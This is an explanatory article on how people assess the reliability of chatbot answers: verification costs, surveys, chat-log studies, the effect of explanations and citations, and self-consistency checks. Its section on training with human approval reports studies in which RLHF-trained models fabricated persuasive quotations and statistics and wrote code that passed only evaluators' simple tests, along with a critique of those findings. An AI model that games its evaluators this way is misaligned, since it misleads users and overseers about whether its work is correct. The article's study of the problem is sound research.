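Thinking of a chatbot as a knowledgeable person causes different mistakes. People may ask a chatbot whether its training included a certain book, because a well-read person can usually remember whether they have read it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI*, Google's Gemini has no more access to that information about itself than about ChatGPT or Claude, because on the prevailing view a model cannot consult its training text afterwards. The article adds that researchers increasingly question this view.

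Older ideas about computers may also affect how far people trust an answer. In a third trivia experiment, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied on confidently worded replies 90% of the time in mathematics and 83% in law. The researchers suggest that people still think of AI as a calculating machine. That idea was a poor fit for the chatbots of 2024, which were often bad at arithmetic, but it fits current ones much better.

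### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on every kind of question before using it, so people see a few answers and guess at the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

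For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses to predict when they would. Its predictions suggest that people learn more from wrong answers than from right ones, with an average predicted chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer might well.

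These would be sensible guesses about a person. Somebody who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do the single-variable kind, which students learn first. A language model's abilities need not build on each other like this. Vafa and colleagues imagine a weak model that can do only arithmetic and a strong one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the weak model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the strong model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If they come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it can do everything the weak model can.

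Real models have made mistakes of this kind. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, correctly tracked which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical puzzle.

The researchers also scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched what each model could do. Let b be the chance that people give the model of answering a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

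y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. People who weigh errors this way should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. After averaging the scores and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, the researchers found that GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse because they give people false confidence.

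That conclusion is shaky because the gap at the strict threshold is tiny, and the expectations came from BERT's predictions, not from people who had used GPT-4. The rescaling also removes the credit GPT-4 deserves for making fewer mistakes. A safer reading is that people would have misjudged all eight models. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the figures imply that people would have given every model a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

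#### Easy and hard questions

People also tend to assume that what is hard for them is hard for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that this assumption distorts people's beliefs. People treat a failure on an easy task, or a success on a hard one, as especially revealing of the AI's overall ability. Similarly, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 finding that people underestimate image-recognition systems that fail on seemingly easy images.

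The effect on what people do may be small. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. They bid an average of 23 cents after seeing failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

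The number of failures mattered slightly more. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool's success rate to hold and didn't mind risk would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. So people bid too little after a good record, and only slightly less after a poor one. But they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and some may have doubted their ability to do that.

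People may also fail to learn from experience where a system is strong and weak. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

The difficulty of a question is still a useful guide, up to a point, to how far to trust the answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on additions, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. The models generally made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder, so a reader is right to be more suspicious of an answer to a hard question. But the models were seldom reliable even on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and was close to perfect on easy ones only in science.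 The models date from 2020 to 2023, and current ones make far fewer mistakes, but readers probably still cannot assume that an AI that answers hard questions correctly will never fail an easy one.

### How much the cues help

Despite these problems, both Steyvers et al. and Palod et al. found that people agree slightly more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

People judge an answer better when they have something to check it against. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers a long story, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. With the study's initial models, they were correct 57% to 59% of the time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked and could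 run their own tests on it. They were correct 69% of the time.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also asked people to judge models' answers. People seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions and many of the anagrams, but on most other questions they did so often enough to be a concern. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, however convincing the answer sounds, but a reader can't check a claim about the largest city near Toronto from the answer alone.

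Some wrong answers are also easy to recognize. Wen and colleagues found that their initial model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending another, or invented evidence unrelated to the question, and readers spotted these faults easily.

### Training on human approval

Developers might unintentionally remove those giveaways when they train a chatbot with a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers or choose the better of two. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers assume ratings collected in a controlled setting reflect what the chatbot's eventual users want. If raters reward answers that merely look right, the training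 can teach the chatbot to write more of them.

Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing people's judgements of two small models before and after such training. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. They had no large set of human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which were similar to the tests their evaluators wrote.

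| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general reward | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. On the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging, and they worked just as hard on both.

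A later check of the code raised serious doubts about the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for how good it sounded, and the model could learn only to persuade.

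Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In their rerun of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not ask people to judge the answers, so they have not shown that the better-trained model's remaining errors are easy to spot. About a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut short, a milder version of the problem.

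Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories also have to cut long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters do not have time to check a long document. Their paper mentioned neither choice, although it described the training as standard practice.

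The size of the original effect is therefore doubtful, but the reply's point about raters is reasonable. The two sets of results make sense if training on approval favours true answers when raters can check them and plausible ones when they can't. People who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions often can't check them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

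Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found a related change when they compared basic models with versions that developers had trained further, in many cases with human feedback. The basic models often replied to hard questions with text that no reader would take for an answer. The further-trained versions got more questions right but also gave many more plausible wrong answers.

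## When to check an answer, and what explanations and sources add

The way an answer reads is weak evidence of whether it is right, so a reader who needs to be sure has to check it against something else, such as an official website or a person who knows the subject. Checking takes time and most answers are right, but a simple calculation shows which ones are worth checking. Many people seem to check out of habit, and in one experiment participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. Chatbots often supply reasons and links that could make checking easier, but people open few of the links, and the reasons make them more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

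### Which checks are worth making

The basic rule is to check an answer when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer wastes 120 minutes, and a check takes 5 minutes and catches every mistake. Never checking wastes an average of 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes per question, while always checking takes 5 minutes. Checking saves time on average when the chance of error is above 5/120, or about 4%, and this chatbot's 5% error rate is only just above that.

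Now suppose some cue flags a fifth of the answers as doubtful. The flagged answers are right only 79% of the time and the others 99% of the time, so the average is still 95%. A flagged answer has an expected loss of 0.21 × 120 = 25 minutes, far more than the time a check takes. An unflagged answer has an expected loss of only 1.2 minutes, so checking it would waste time. Checking only the flagged answers takes an average of 1 minute per question, and mistakes among the rest add 0.96 minutes, for a total of about 2 minutes. That is less than half the time needed to check everything.

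Real checks miss some mistakes. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a version of the rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. A better check is worth its extra cost only if that cost is no more than the loss from an error, multiplied by the chance that there is an error to catch and by the improvement in the chance of catching it. For a reader deciding whether to check at all, this becomes

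p × d × L > c

where d is the chance that the check catches a mistake. In the example, checking everything beats checking nothing only if d is above 83%.

A reader who finds a mistake also has to correct it. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who catches an error in the AI's work redoes the task without the AI. More thorough checking also takes more effort in the model, because a quick look catches only obvious errors, while subtle ones may require an independent calculation or an expert. It can therefore make sense to check most answers quickly and only a few thoroughly.

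The table shows the average cost per question, in minutes, under three sets of assumptions.

| What the reader checks | Check catches every mistake | Check catches 80% of mistakes | Check catches every mistake, but each takes 20 minutes to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Everything | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| A fifth, chosen by the cue above | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| A fifth, chosen by a weak cue | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

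The last row shows how much the cue matters. The good cue flags 84% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones, for an AUC of about 0.84. The weak cue has an AUC of 0.59, about the same as people reading the models' default explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. It flags only 37% of the wrong answers, so a reader who relies on it does barely better than one who checks everything.

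*When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when a person should confirm the steps of a long task that an AI agent is carrying out. The model counts only time, though mistakes can do other kinds of harm. The paper suggests that future versions of the model might require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the system seems. It also argues that occasional checks remain somewhat useful as errors become rare, because they keep people's trust in line with the system's real performance. Someone who checks only flagged answers would not notice if the unflagged ones got worse.

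#### Long answers

Many answers contain dozens of claims, and a reader will probably check only a few of them. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) addresses how much to trust the whole text when those few turn out to be true.

Suppose that 30% of ten-claim summaries contain one false claim. If a reader checks two claims at random and finds both correct, the chance that the summary contains an error falls only from 30% to 26%, because the check had just a one-in-five chance of including any false claim. If the summary had 40 claims, the same check would lower the chance only to 29%. To get it below 10%, the reader would have to check eight claims out of ten, or 30 out of 40. Adding true claims to a text therefore makes a successful spot check less informative (the "true-claim padding effect" in the paper). A reader who needs only one of the claims does much better to check that one.

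### How often people say they check

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

The most common methods of checking an answer were looking up more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seeing what other people online had written about the topic. The rarest methods included comparing answers from several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was.

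Checking answers "some of the time" could mean checking one in a hundred or 99. Respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that they often double-checked answers, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale. But they were almost neutral (3.1) on whether they fact-checked only when the information seemed obviously false. Anyone who does that will miss every convincing mistake. Respondents were also close to neutral on whether fact-checking takes too much time, though one person the researchers interviewed separately said they probably skip it when in a rush.

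The figure for people who always check is far below the 38% in the survey by Ryser and colleagues. Warren and colleagues asked how often people used each of seven methods, which may be a stricter standard than a general question about checking. The samples also differed, and neither survey measured what people actually did.

When asked why they checked answers, 58.5% of the US respondents chose making sure that the information was accurate for their own use, and 52.2% chose making sure before they shared it. Fewer (38.9%) chose the importance of the subject, although the size of the possible loss is half of the rule. Although 81% reported at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. This confidence is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people did little better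 than guess, unless the respondents were thinking of answers they had looked up.

### What chat logs show

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had made public, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers record their conversations. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these replies, 28.7% questioned the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it.

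A language model sorted the replies. When it labelled a reply as questioning the answer, a human reviewer agreed about nine times in ten, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

A log like this doesn't record what people do outside the chat. Someone who confirms the answer on an official website and moves on to the next question counts as having accepted it without a check. Someone who finds a mistake there and tells the chatbot counts as disputing the answer. Someone who finds a mistake and closes the chat doesn't appear at all, because every exchange in the data includes a reply. The log also doesn't record clicks on sources.

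The log therefore leaves out the two methods that people in the YouGov survey used most. It also counts "Are you sure?" as checking, although that question goes to the same model that gave the answer. So the 28.7% figure measures how often people question a chatbot within the chat, and the share of answers they verify could be higher or lower.

Users also questioned the chatbot much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned the chatbot in over 70% of those replies. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than help with writing (5.2%). The log doesn't show whether these users were unusually suspicious or had received unusually bad answers.

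Biswas and Lin also found that the chatbot appealed to an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, in 31.9% of the relevant exchanges. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. A reader who sees "experts recommend" without a name or link isn't told where to find the evidence.

Both percentages are rough. The researchers found the appeals to authority by searching for set phrases, and in a small sample about a third of the matches were false positives, which would put the true share nearer 21%. The records also leave out some of the sources that users saw. Perplexity, an AI search engine, normally lists its sources, but only 0.5% of its recorded answers include a web address. The gap between claimed and available evidence was therefore probably smaller for users than it appears in the records.

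### Which answers people check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied what people do outside the chat by having 199 participants install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited. The participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that got three right and three wrong. They could follow links in the chatbot's answers, click a button that opened a Google search for the question, or use any other source.

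Most participants checked either every answer or none. Excluding visits to AI tools, 82 participants visited outside websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether an answer was checked depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. Participants were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so they had no useful cue for deciding which answers to check.

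They did visit websites more often for questions they thought were hard for the chatbot. But they rated the difficulty after answering, so a confusing search may have led them to rate a question as harder.

The same problem affects the study's main explanation, which is that existing trust shapes the decision to verify. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who trusted chatbots more visited fewer outside pages, but they measured trust at the end of the experiment. Catching the chatbot in several mistakes might well have lowered a participant's trust by then.

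Participants who visited more ordinary websites were not more accurate. The questions probably explain much of this, because the researchers designed them to be confusing and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The researchers' answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several websites wrongly describe the elephants as the first. A participant who doubted the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" could easily have found a page that agreed with it. Searching the web for these questions is an example of a check with a low d, though it should catch more mistakes on ordinary questions.

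#### A warm chatbot

Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The other half used one that gave the same answers in a friendly style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" The friendly style made no clear difference to whether people checked the answers.

The chatbot's friendliness may have made participants more likely to agree with it. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed were about twice as high with the friendly version, after adjusting for other factors. Yazan and colleagues treat this as a subconscious cause of overreliance. But the odds were also 1.9 times as high when the chatbot was right, although that result and the one for all answers together narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The simplest reading is that friendliness may make people agree a little more in general, with no sign of a particular effect on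 wrong answers.

Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may differ from most people in how much they trust software, so the exact split between habitual checkers and non-checkers is uncertain.

### How explanations and sources change reliance

A chatbot can show evidence to people who won't look for it themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied two common additions to answers, explanations and clickable sources. They use "explanation" to mean the details that follow an answer and support it, which don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. Yet nine of the 16 people in their first study thought ChatGPT's explanations described more or less faithfully how it had worked out its answers.

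#### The think-aloud study

In June 2024, the 16 participants each used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to answer three questions while thinking aloud. One question was on general knowledge, one was on health or law, and one was a calculation. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open any links ChatGPT gave them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants adopted the wrong answer in nine. In the remaining case, it didn't answer. Participants' average confidence on a seven-point scale was 6.0 when they adopted a right answer and 6.2 when they adopted a wrong one.

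Participants then tried the same questions again with a list of suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their answers in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases, mostly in answers they had kept, and fell in eight.

Reading the sources seemed more useful. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first and noticed the error only after checking the sources. But participants who checked sources still accepted a wrong answer in four of 30 cases.

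#### The controlled experiment

The first study was too small to measure these effects, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person saw a fictional AI called Theta answer eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Theta got four right and four wrong. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the explanations and Perplexity to find the links. Participants did not learn how accurate Theta was or which answers were right.

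| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When participants saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

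Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But even with sources, participants accepted right answers only 5.2 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, slightly better than guessing. Without sources, they did worse than guessing.

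Whether a chatbot should give explanations along with its sources depends on how often it is right. With Theta right half of the time, participants got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 71% with sources alone and 77% with both, because people given only sources reject more right answers by mistake, and this AI would give many more right answers. On this calculation, giving both is better for any AI that is right more than about 57% of the time, unless wrong answers are unusually harmful. For the 95% AI, sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least 14 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

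Explanations and sources also reassured people when Theta was wrong. Participants' average confidence in their final answer was 4.9 out of 7 when Theta gave only a wrong answer, and 5.6 when it added an explanation and sources. In the first case, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 26% in the second. Explanations and sources can therefore make readers feel no need to look for a mistake, even though they might help readers find one.

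#### Clicking on the links

Participants opened at least one link for only 26% of the answers that included links. As in the browser study, people differed greatly. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 did so for all four answers that had them.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked the source links chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who ignored the links and about 20% for people who had none. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. They also spent about one more minute on each question.

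People who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though Kim and colleagues found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. The linked page may be long, and the reader has to find the relevant passage and notice that it conflicts with the AI's answer. Fake or irrelevant links would presumably help even less.

#### Contradictions within an answer

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put roughly half the population in Brazil. In another, it claimed that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

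Participants accepted these answers 69.7% of the time, even though the answers conflicted with their own supporting details. They accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and about 73% of wrong answers with no explanation. So a contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers did not plant the contradictions. All three came up by chance in particular questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less tempting anyway. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers.

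A reader who looked for contradictions would have caught three of the 12 wrong answers in this set without rejecting any of the 12 right ones. The other nine wrong answers had consistent explanations.

### Citations as a sign of trustworthiness

Links can affect people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) by giving some people citations unrelated to the answer. Their 303 participants each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants could see its web address by hovering over it.

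Some participants received valid citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others received random ones, taken from the results for earlier participants' questions. Even the valid citations were not the sources of the answer, because the researchers found them after ChatGPT had written it.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations raised trust less than valid ones did, but they still raised it overall. The researchers did not assess whether the answers were correct, so the experiment does not show whether citations help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

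Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check when they are already suspicious, which is plausible, but finding an irrelevant web address also gave participants good reason to become suspicious. When participants checked random citations, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A glance at the address therefore seems to have been enough to remove the trust that a bad citation added. Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about one in ten.

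## What asking the same question again can show

Opening a source and finding the right passage takes effort, and few people do it, but asking the chatbot the same question again takes seconds. Models choose their words partly at random, so the second answer may contradict the first, in which case at least one is wrong. If the two match, the answer is somewhat more likely to be right. It may still be false, because both answers come from the same model, which may tend to repeat the same mistake.

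### What five matching answers are worth

Suppose a chatbot gets two kinds of question equally often. On stable questions, it gives its main answer 95% of the time and one other answer the remaining 5%. On unstable questions, the split is 55% to 45%. A reader who asks once sees one fluent answer either way.

Two answers disagree when one is the main answer and the other is the rival, which happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time on stable questions and 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time on unstable ones. All five answers match 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵ = 77% of the time on stable questions and 0.55⁵ + 0.45⁵ = 7% of the time on unstable ones. Five matching answers therefore raise the chance that the question is stable from 50% to 0.774 / (0.774 + 0.069), or about 92%.

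| Times asked | All agree, stable question | All agree, unstable question | Chance the question is stable if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 50.5% | 64% |
| 3 | 86% | 26% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 7% | 92% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.3% | 99.5% |

With only two answers, a conflict is stronger evidence than a match. A match raises the chance that the question is stable from 50% to 64%, while a conflict raises the chance that it is unstable from 50% to 84%. If five answers split three to two, the question is almost certainly unstable (96%). A four-to-one split is much weaker evidence, since the question still has a 39% chance of being stable.

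Asking the same question again doesn't show how often the main answer is true. If the main answer is false for one in ten questions with stable answers, repeated asking can't justify more than 90% confidence in it.

### Turning agreement into a score

Engineers use repeated answers in a method called self-consistency. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the software samples several answers, each with its own chain of reasoning, and returns the most common one:

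ŷ = arg max_y Σ_i 1[y_i = y]

Here y_i is the i-th answer, and the term in brackets is 1 if that answer matches the candidate y and 0 if it doesn't. Voting over 40 samples raised the score of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. Voting works best when the wrong answers differ from each other. If they are all different, the correct answer can still win the vote even when the model is right only 30% of the time.

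The share of sampled answers that match the most common one can serve as a confidence score. If eight out of ten answers match, the score is 0.8. It is easy to calculate when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but harder when they are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample ten answers to a question, and a language model compares them. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The researchers then measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. The simplest version of the formula, which needs only the text of the answers, is

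H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split six to four, it is 0.67. If six agree and the other four all differ, it is 1.23, although the share that match the winner is still 0.6. Ten different answers give 2.30, the maximum.

In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked what the cancer drug Sotorasib targets. It sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The two differ by a single letter, so a reader who doesn't know the drug would have no reason to doubt either. But they fall into separate groups, which raises the entropy.

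The grouping can be too strict. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. Yona and colleagues avoid this by defining a model's confidence in an answer as the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it, since a year does not contradict a date within it.

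Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues used software to split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and to write questions that each claim would answer. They then asked the model each question several times. A reader can do something similar by asking separately about the one date or figure that matters.

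### How well agreement separates right from wrong

Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of tasks and models. A version that ignored meaning and used only word probabilities averaged 0.69. The models are now old, but Yona and colleagues found similar figures when they reviewed published results for several confidence signals, including semantic entropy. AUC on realistic factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85.

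That is much better than the 0.59 or so that people achieved by reading single answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but it is still too low to filter out most errors without losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 and found that cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would at first answer 750 correctly and 250 wrongly. After the cut, it would answer about 360 correctly and 50 wrongly and withhold the rest, so about one in eight of the answers it still gave would be wrong.

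With a better signal, the same cut would discard fewer valid answers, about 28% at an AUC of 0.85 and less than 5% at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues know of no method that comes close to 0.95 on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A reader can keep more valid answers by looking up the doubtful ones instead of discarding them.

### Errors that repeat

Asking again cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 on science questions when the errors varied, but 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The second score fell below 0.5 because the researchers had selected errors that never varied, while correct answers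 sometimes do, so the errors looked slightly more reliable. In two families of models, larger versions made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

A model is especially likely to repeat popular misconceptions when asked again, because they appear many times in its training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions.

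Newer models also repeat many of their errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, most from professional exams. They asked each question in its original form and in sets of three variants, for example with the wording changed, the options reordered or irrelevant text added. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the variants, and 47% were identical in all of them.

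Consistent answers were still more likely to be right. The models were wrong on 6% of the questions they answered consistently and 34% of those they answered inconsistently. Most errors were consistent because nearly 90% of all answers were.

Agreement was a much weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed samples that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. On science questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. In Ding's small check on newer Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, the equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 36%.

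These error rates depend partly on how hard the test is. The table shows how much better each model did when its answers agreed than it did overall. It also includes results from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), in which models answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times each.

| Questions | Model | Right overall | Right when answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
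| Law school admission | GPT-5 | 97% | 99% or more |
| Finance | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 94% |
| Graduate science | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Graduate science | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |
| Graduate science | GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |

The studies define agreement differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But in four of the five, agreement raised the share of right answers by only two to six percentage points. These models usually give the same answer when asked again, so a reader learns little from a match. Disagreement is rarer and more useful. In Ku's data, GPT-5's five answers were not all the same on about 75 questions, and its first answer was wrong on at least 18 of them, or 24%. On the other 962 questions, at most 1% of its answers were wrong.

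In Ku's paper, GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote over five answers corrected 18 of them without changing any right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together, voting corrected about half of the first-answer errors. These figures seem to contradict Ku's conclusion that leading models' errors are deterministic, with the same wrong choice usually appearing five times out of five.

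*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, also attributes most errors to stable false beliefs. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get a second version of a question wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. For Google's Gemini, the ratio was 10.7. But a model with no stable false beliefs can also produce such ratios if some questions are harder for it than others. For example, a model that guesses between two answers on a tenth of the questions, and is always right on the rest, would have a ratio of 19.

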